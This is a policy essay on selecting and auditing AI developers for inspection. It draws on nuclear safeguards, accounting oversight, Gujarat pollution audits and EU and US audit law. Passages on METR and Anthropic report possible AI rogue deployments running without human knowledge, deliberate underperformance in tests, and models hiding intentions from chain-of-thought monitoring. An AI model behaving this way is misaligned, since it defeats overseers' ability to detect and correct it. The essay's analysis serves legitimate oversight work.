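Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second kind of alert could add to the register a model that its provider had failed to notify. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf. The Commission's 2025 implementing rules allow the panel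 up to 60 members.

Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, in either of two situations:

- it wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient;
- it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the panel.

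For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can fine a provider that refuses access, up to the same maximum as for other violations. Article 92 leaves the detailed procedure to implementing rules, including how the Commission chooses the outside experts. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions a right to enter a company's offices or data centres.

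Expert alerts are a form of risk-based targeting that relies on expert suspicion instead of a score. They have the same weakness as scores fitted to past inspections, because experts are most likely to raise an alert about a model that they or others have been able to test. Experts will rarely have grounds for an alert about an internal model that nobody outside the company has used.

The only known uses of these powers so far are the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies, nearly all of the providers, so the choice of companies mattered little. However, the replies are the providers' own accounts of what they did. The AI Office will have to be more selective once it starts to evaluate models, because testing a model takes far more work than reading a reply.

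The Act may allow the AI Office to select some models for evaluation by lottery. It lets the office investigate systemic-risk models "in particular" after an alert, which suggests that an alert is not required. The office could therefore announce that it will evaluate a certain number of these models each year and choose some of them at random. A provider might object that a request for access must state reasons, and that a lottery is no reason to single out its model. The office could answer that routine checks are a way to investigate systemic risk, and that random selection does not single out any provider. The case for a lottery is much weaker for models below the systemic-risk class, because the Act allows the office to evaluate them only after information has proved insufficient.

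### Inspecting ten developers

Random selection suits companies that use AI, but it makes little sense for frontier developers. In 2024, the OPCW visited 39 per cent of the 28 sites declared for the most dangerous class of chemicals. If an AI authority visited the same share of ten developers, it would miss six each year, and one of those could cause a catastrophe.

The authority can instead visit all ten and draw lots over what it examines inside each. Suppose every developer has ten models and the authority has time to test 40 a year. It could draw four developers and test all their models, or go to all ten and test four models at each, chosen by lot. Any given model has a 40 per cent chance of a test either way. But suppose one developer has broken the rules with three of its ten models. If the authority draws companies, it has a 40 per cent chance of testing any of the three. If it visits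 every company, the chance that all four tested models come from the seven good ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1/6

so it has an 83 per cent chance of testing at least one of the three. It would also see every developer's security and safety procedures each year.

This takes more of the inspectors' time, because they need to learn how each company's systems work before they can test anything, and they would have to do so ten times instead of four. The learning should take less time after the first year if the same inspectors return, though the authority would have to guard against their growing too close to the company.

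The authority need not give all of a company's models the same chance of selection. The most capable models could do the most harm, so for a developer with ten models, the authority might test the two strongest every year and choose two of the other eight at random. Each of those eight would then have a 25 per cent chance of being tested. If the authority tested only the strongest models, a developer could break the rules with any of the others without risking a test. The authority could select training runs the same way, always checking the largest and choosing at random among the rest.

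Random inspection dates help more when a violation can become dangerous quickly. Fixed visits every three months are frequent enough for the three-month training run in the earlier example. If a run takes only one month, a developer that knows the schedule can start just after a visit and finish before the next. Suppose the authority instead decides at random each morning whether to visit that day, with a chance of 4 in 365. It still makes four visits a year on average, but any one-month period has a 28 per cent chance of a visit, however recently inspectors last came. For a three-month period the chance is 63 per cent, whereas a fixed schedule guarantees a visit. An authority concerned about both short and long runs could keep its regular visits and add some at random.

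An authority can't learn as much from random selection as the workplace regulators did, because there are so few AI companies. The Californian study compared hundreds of workplaces, and ten developers are too few to show whether inspections reduce violations. Randomly selecting models and training runs instead of companies gives more cases, but those from one company share staff and procedures, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate companies.

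## When the regulated party decides what is offered for inspection

Inspecting a random sample of a developer's models works only if the sample is drawn from all of its models. Suppose a company has 100 sites and breaks the rules at five. If inspectors choose 10 of the 100 at random and recognise every violation they see, they have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the company draws up the list and leaves those five off, inspectors will find none of them, even if they visit all the other 95.

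The company can do this without lying about any site that inspectors visit. It only has to know, or suspect, where its violations are, and to control at least one of these choices:

- whether to take part in inspections at all;
- which sites or activities to list;
- which model, or which version of a model, to submit;
- when the examination takes place.

A developer can decline to be inspected at all, or it can submit its public models and withhold its internal ones. A company that breaks the rules only some of the time also benefits from choosing the date, because it can invite inspectors when it is complying. Some foreign drug plants have part of the same advantage because they receive 12 weeks' notice of inspections.

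### Safeguards on listed facilities

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies *safeguards*, a combination of accounting checks, measurements, cameras and inspections meant to detect diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. What it may examine in a country depends on its agreement with that country's government.

The narrowest safeguards agreements cover only specified facilities and materials. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have such agreements. Often a facility came under safeguards because a foreign supplier made that a condition of selling the reactor or its fuel. The IAEA acknowledges that it doesn't have access to all nuclear facilities in these countries. Each year it concludes only that the items under safeguards remained in peaceful use.

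India negotiated its current arrangement in return for nuclear trade with the United States. Its separation plan of March 2006 would place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. According to the plan's text in Outlook India, this would raise the share of thermal capacity under safeguards from 19 to 65 per cent. The Congressional Research Service counted eight of the 14 reactors as additions to the safeguarded list.

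Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, lists the reactors India offered for inspection and those it withheld. The 14 offered were six in Rajasthan and two each at Tarapur, Kudankulam, Kakrapar and Narora. India withheld both thermal reactors at Kalpakkam, all four at Kaiga and the two newest at Tarapur, a total of 2,400 megawatts. At Tarapur, inspectors could therefore visit two of the four reactors. India also excluded its two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The prime minister told the Parliament of India that the breeder programme was still at the research and development stage.

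India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) called the choice of facilities "solely an Indian determination". The ministry explained that the country's weapons programme had grown out of its civilian one, which made the two hard to separate. It also said it had considered each facility's location and importance to national security.

The 65 per cent therefore can't be treated as a random sample. India could get more plutonium for weapons without breaking the agreement by taking it from the reactors it had kept off the list. Safeguards on the 14 listed reactors would detect diversion only from those 14.

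### The nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It requires all members except these five to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither problem.

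President Johnson responded by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation gives this history in *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the other three eventually followed.

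Under the American agreement, the US government alone decides which facilities are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone chooses which of them to inspect. The government can remove a facility from the eligible list if the facility takes on national security work. It can also move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one.

The list had more than 200 facilities when the agreement took effect in December 1980. The IAEA began with two power reactors and one fuel plant, and until 1988 it switched to a different three about every two years. The NRC, which licenses the commercial sites, counts more than 250 of them as eligible. It reports that the IAEA inspected 13, or about 5 per cent, between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* gives the number as 12 and adds that, as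 of December 2020, the IAEA had selected none for inspection since 2010.

These counts leave out government sites, where the United States has placed some surplus weapons material under safeguards. Even so, Hiroshima for Peace lists only one American facility, a storage site, as under safeguards in 2022. In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards at a total of ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

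Cost is the main reason for the small numbers. When governments worked out the details around 1970, the United States and Britain had about as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting all the American and British facilities would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. It would also have achieved little, because a country that may lawfully keep nuclear weapons doesn't violate the treaty by making more.

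Australia proposed as a compromise that the IAEA fully inspect only facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. The agency now also considers whether selecting a facility would meet another legal obligation, give its staff experience with new methods, or save money by checking material before its export to a country under full safeguards.

A few visits were enough to show Japan and West Germany that American firms bore some of the same burden. The arrangement would work badly for catching violators, because the inspected government chooses which facilities are on the list and can remove them.

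### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Most other NPT members have *comprehensive* agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so the government formally has no choice about what to include. But until the 1990s, the IAEA learned what material a country had mainly from the government's own declarations, and its inspectors went to the places the government had declared.

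Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding that any had been diverted. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections had not covered. The IAEA could already request special inspections, but it had not used that power to look for undeclared plants.

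In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model *Additional Protocol*, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. A country that does so must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs, which may pick up traces of past work with uranium.

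The IAEA's conclusions for 2023 depended on the type of agreement:

| Agreement | Countries | What the IAEA concluded had remained in peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with the protocol, evaluation complete | 74 | All nuclear material |
| Comprehensive, with the protocol, evaluation still under way | 62 | Declared nuclear material |
| Comprehensive, without the protocol | 45 | Declared nuclear material |
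| Specified items only | 3 | The items under safeguards |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material in the selected facilities, apart from permitted withdrawals |

Syria, which has no protocol in force, shows how little the conclusion about declared material can mean. The IAEA considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was a reactor that Syria should have declared. It still concluded that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful activities in 2023, since that conclusion does not cover anything undeclared.

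Iran's case is evidence of both the protocol's value and its main weakness. Inspectors used the wider access to visit three undeclared locations, and the IAEA was still asking about man-made uranium particles at one of them in 2023. But Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed the agency's extra monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it has since lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. By mid-2025, 138 countries with comprehensive agreements had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Joining remains voluntary, so a government that plans to hide something can stay out.

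### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

An outside authority can sometimes stop the party it inspects from choosing what to offer for inspection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions cooperated, according to National Law Review, but in 2021 the board determined that the Chinese authorities were preventing full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. Among other things, they had denied access to audits of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

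Under a law that Congress passed in 2020, three consecutive years of obstructed inspections would lead to a ban on trading shares of the companies these firms audited, according to the Journal of Accountancy. About 200 companies based in China faced removal from American exchanges.

In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting them. Inspectors could see complete audit papers and question the auditors. The SEC's summary of the agreement, *Statement of Protocol*, states that China could not redact the papers. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the real test would be whether the promised access existed in practice. To find out, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong over nine weeks, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET*.

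The PCAOB selected KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong, and examined four audits at each, including some of the types that China had previously withheld. It found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PwC's. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct.

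The board noted that high rates are common when it inspects a jurisdiction for the first time. Eight audits at two firms are too few to estimate a rate for the whole country, especially because inspectors tend to choose audits they consider risky. The published totals also don't show whether the formerly withheld audits were worse than the others. The episode is better evidence about access, because a credible threat to 200 companies got inspectors into files they had requested for years without success.

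### Voluntary testing of AI models

The government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States have no comparable threat. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has tested models from both companies and from Google. The institutes can ask for a particular model or more time, but the developer decides which version to hand over and when. The developer also sets the release date, which limits how long testers have to influence the release.

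METR has obtained wider access, also by consent. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information such as how the companies used them. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR, describes its work negotiating the agreements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

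The assessment covers four companies that agreed to take part. If, as estimated earlier, five to fifteen companies have models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, these four make up 27 to 80 per cent of them. METR's *Featured Research* also names Amazon as a partner in piloting risk assessments and xAI as a company that has provided access for evaluations, but neither is among the four.

Whether a company participates also affects how often outsiders review it. METR's *Updates* shows that by the end of May 2026 METR had published three reviews of developers' risk reports, and Anthropic had written all of the reports reviewed. A company that lets reviewers in attracts more published criticism than one that doesn't, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to which company is safest.

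A developer's refusal to be assessed can be evidence that it is hiding violations. Suppose two of ten developers are hiding serious violations and both decline an assessment, as do two compliant developers that want to protect trade secrets. Half of the four that declined are violators, compared with a fifth of all ten. An authority with legal powers could reasonably inspect those four first. This works only if someone publishes who was asked and who declined, and it works less well when more developers have legitimate reasons to refuse.

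A bad result among volunteers is harder to dismiss than a good one. If careful companies are more willing to let METR assess them, its finding about rogue deployments would probably apply at least as strongly to companies that didn't take part. But willingness may have little to do with care, since a large company can more easily spare staff to answer an assessor's questions.

### What a reviewer can conclude from supplied evidence

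A developer that agrees to an assessment still chooses much of the evidence. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of *sabotage* by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees and describes how METR reached that view over about two months.

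Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its own capability thresholds. METR also asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed to be true, including that the model had shown no sign of deliberately underperforming in tests and that Anthropic knew of nothing else essential that it had not shared. METR asked for employees to be able to read the answers so that they could spot false ones.

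The follow-up questions exposed at least one error. Developers can read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such things down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

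Other answers were harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute, a measure that combines computation with better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the company's answers for misrepresentation, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

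METR could still do a lot with the material it had. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had changed its report. One remaining objection was that a model might pursue bad aims without writing about them. METR also recommended that Anthropic collect and document incidents more thoroughly, because the absence of worrying incidents means little if nobody has looked for them.

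How far a clean file should reassure a reviewer depends on whether the developer would have disclosed a problem. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw known to its developer. If the developer would disclose such a flaw nine times out of ten, a file without one lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

or about 1 per cent. If the developer would disclose it only one time in ten, the chance falls to just 9 per cent. Checklists and private interviews help because they make concealment riskier. They can't reveal a flaw that the developer hasn't noticed either, which only independent testing might find.

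Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not change its conclusions. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, so it avoids most of the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its auditor.

### The case for voluntary offers

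Where no law requires an inspection, the alternative to a voluntary one may be no inspection. METR's access to internal models and records of their use went beyond what most AI laws provide, because many of those laws barely cover systems that a company uses only internally. All four companies might have refused an assessor who demanded to choose everything it inspected.

Voluntary offers can also help bring about binding rules. The American and British offers of 1967 helped persuade West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries to accept the NPT, which obliged them to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. AI developers that have already hosted assessors might find a legal requirement less alarming, and might even support one that also bound their competitors. But they could equally argue that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary.

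Inspectors also need practice. Between 1983 and 1985, the IAEA made unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which gave it experience with a technology it would have to safeguard elsewhere. METR, working with Anthropic, tested a checklist and an interview procedure that a public authority could adopt.

Developers could keep their right to refuse and still give outsiders a better basis for judgement. A company might give an institute a complete list of its large models, including internal ones, and let the institute choose which to test and when. If the company withheld two of ten, it would have to record the refusal and give a general reason, such as a customer's confidentiality. The institute could then publish that it had been able to choose from 80 per cent of the company's large models. The two withheld models might still contain a violation,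 but a regulator would know that they existed and could ask about them.

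## When the developer chooses and pays its auditor

An institute that could pick models from a complete list would still need the developer's consent. A law can remove the right to refuse by requiring every large developer to have an independent audit each year, which gives 100 per cent coverage on paper. But such laws usually let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and switch firms the next year. An auditor who writes a critical report may therefore lose the client, and leaving a known violation out of the report serves the public no better than missing it.

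The problem is older than AI. Companies generally choose the firms that audit their accounts, and New York City's hiring law has employers commission their own bias audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They tested an alternative in Gujarat with the regulator from the inspection experiment described earlier.

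### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential must commission an audit every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator. A plant that doesn't submit an audit risks closure.

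The rules also limit each audit team to 15 plants a year and bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can withdraw the certification of an auditor that files inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not produce reliable audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

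The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A comparison group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
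- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, on unannounced visits that typically took place about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the comparison group, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reports with measurements under both systems.

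### False reports and actual pollution

Auditors chosen by the plants tended to report readings just below the limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, they reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the colleges reported 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent. The table gives approximate figures calculated from the study's estimates.

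| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, as measured by the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, as reported by auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' figure | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only about 35 of every 100 excessive readings. About 30 per cent of plants also submitted no audit, with or without the reform. If those plants polluted as much as the others, audits revealed only about a quarter of the excessive readings, even though the rule nominally covered every plant. The real share was probably lower, because the study suggests that especially dirty plants in the comparison group were more likely to skip the audit.

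About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was lower at the plants in the reformed system by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

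This fits the regulator's habit of punishing mainly extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was above ten times the limit.

The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few comparison plants with very high readings. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

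Better audits may have achieved more than extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers to the project's funder, gives early results from the experiment that doubled inspections. The extra visits reduced pollution by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations or so, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. The estimates for audits and inspections are too imprecise to rank the two policies with confidence. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

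### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each change contributed.

There is weaker evidence for two of them. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay. Reports from the comparison group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement also helped. Auditors in the comparison group reported more accurately after the colleges had measured at one of their plants.

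The results rule out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had chosen it.

The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency win business even when someone occasionally repeats their measurements. An assigned auditor may skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them, and without a fixed fee it could charge the plant extra for a good report. Higher pay alone would achieve little, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the money and work as before.

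A government that copies only one part of the reform therefore can't count on the same results. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the effects might fade over a longer period if the people repeating the measurements start colluding with auditors.

### Who appoints the auditor under AI rules

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The developer hires the auditor. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the yearly audit a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation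 and $3 million for later ones.

According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of certain conflicts of interest. It judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to send the audit report to the state and publish a redacted version. Cooley warns that regulators could use these reports as "roadmaps" to a company's weaknesses and that the reports could become evidence in lawsuits. These risks give a developer another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

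California's legislature has considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use it as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. Developers could choose among the certifiers, and this legal protection would give them more reason to choose a lenient one. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to be audited.

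The federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create two kinds of examination. In one, a "large" frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

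A developer could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The bill therefore also requires "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain an *independent verification organisation*. This is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says these verifiers would have access to unredacted material. PRIA's unofficial summary, *FRONTIER Act*, says developers would have to use one at least every six months.

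To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The department would revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved lacked acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule rewards candour only if somebody discovers that the safeguards were inadequate. Lawsuits would rarely reveal this, because the bill gives verifiers broad immunity, according to PRIA.

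The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and by early September had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hopes for a hearing in November and thinks a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, the first time it has supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If the bill passes, it would displace the Illinois audit rule, possibly before the first Illinois audit.

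The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary promise by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Rule | Who must be audited | How often | Who appoints the examiner | Who accredits it | What it examines or may demand |
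|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly | The developer | Apparently nobody | Compliance with the Act; internal controls |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Nobody; certification is voluntary | When a developer seeks it | The developer | The attorney general | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Depends on other laws | Depends on other laws | A state agency enrols auditors | Depends on other laws |
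| FRONTIER Act, audit | Large developers | Yearly | The developer | Nobody; the auditor must show competence | Compliance with the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers | At least every six months | The developer | The Commerce Department | Adequacy of safeguards; access to unredacted material |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | No binding schedule | The company | No public authority | Whatever the company agrees to |

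None of these rules lets a public authority choose the auditor. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it allows the developer to pay for the audit, so the auditor still depends on the developer for its fee.

A revocable licence gives an examiner a reason to be honest, and that reason is stronger when the examiner has more clients. Suppose each client brings in $1 million in profit a year and the examiner expects to keep it for four more years. If a critical report has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, it costs the examiner $2 million on average. If a false report is discovered, the examiner loses its licence and all its clients, which are worth $40 million if it has ten and $8 million if it has two. An examiner that considers only money will then be honest if the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent with ten clients,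 or 25 per cent with two. Frontier AI has perhaps ten potential clients, so most examiners would have few.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It also notes that the companies announced a partnership in December 2025, which includes a joint business group.

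A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Suppose the examiner with ten clients in the example above also earns $5 million a year from a joint venture with one of them, and a critical report would put that income at the same risk. The report would then cost the examiner $12 million on average instead of $2 million. If losing its licence would not affect the joint venture, the chance of discovery needed to keep it honest rises from 5 to 30 per cent. American law already limits the other services that accounting firms can sell to the companies they audit.

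Accenture's size partly answers this concern, because a company with revenue of about $70 billion a year could give up Anthropic's fees more easily than a small evaluator that depended on them. But the managers who run the joint group might care a great deal about losing it, even if the loss would hardly affect the company as a whole. A strict ban on commercial ties would exclude many large consultancies, which sell AI services themselves, and leave the work to a few specialists. Some of the letter's signatories might gain from that, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

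It is unclear whether Accenture could act as Anthropic's auditor under the FRONTIER Act. The bill does not define "financial interest", so a court or the Commerce Department would have to decide whether the two companies' joint business group counts as one. Accenture would probably find it harder to get a verifier's licence, because verifiers must be independent of the whole AI industry.

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. These pilots would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still decide which evaluators to admit and whether to invite them back. The Accenture appointment is too recent to judge Faculty by its findings.

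### Assignment, pooled fees and rotation

Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors at random each year, fix their pay and hire outside experts to re-check their work. An AI authority could similarly keep a list of licensed auditors, exclude those with business ties to a given developer and pick one of the rest at random.

Assigning auditors by lottery is useful even if few people are qualified, which is the usual objection. If an authority had licensed six auditors and four had ties to the developer, it would draw from only two, but the developer still couldn't reject the winner for being too strict or dismiss it afterwards. Even with only one eligible auditor, the authority could protect it from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there are enough verifiers. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent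 verification, takes no money from corporations, which shows at least that such groups can find other funding.

Pooled fees would be fairly easy to arrange. Illinois will already charge large developers to help pay for administering its law, as Cooley notes, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It would have to set the fee high enough, and the fund in Gujarat paid nearly twice what plants had been paying. But a fixed fee rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible, so the state would need some way to check the work.

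Rotation, which requires a company to change its auditor after a set number of years, seems to be a weak remedy on its own. Gujarat's auditors reported falsely despite the three-year limit, probably because the plant also chose the next auditor and a lenient firm could always find other clients. Before the 2002 reform, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

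Rotation also wastes expertise. A new audit team has to learn how the developer trains its models, runs its tests and keeps its records. If that takes two months, an auditor who changes every year spends a sixth of its time learning, while one appointed for three years spends an eighteenth. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor must invest heavily in getting to know a client. An authority could appoint an auditor for a single, non-renewable term of three or four years and bar the developer from dismissing it. The auditor would have time to learn and would not need to please the developer to be reappointed, though it might still hope for other work from the developer later.

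The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act schedule audits by the calendar and don't require one before each release, so an unfamiliar auditor's slow start would mostly delay the report. Developers may fear that it would also delay a new model, but that objection would be much stronger under a law that required a clean audit before release.

### Public auditors and re-checks

Government auditors would have no client to please, but Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body might need hundreds of them. Setting up even a small office takes political effort. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, sums up its criticism of the bill.

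Re-checking private audits takes fewer people. The PCAOB re-checks company audits by reviewing the auditors' files. In the Gujarat re-checks, the colleges went further and repeated the measurements themselves. An AI authority could likewise rerun some of an auditor's tests.

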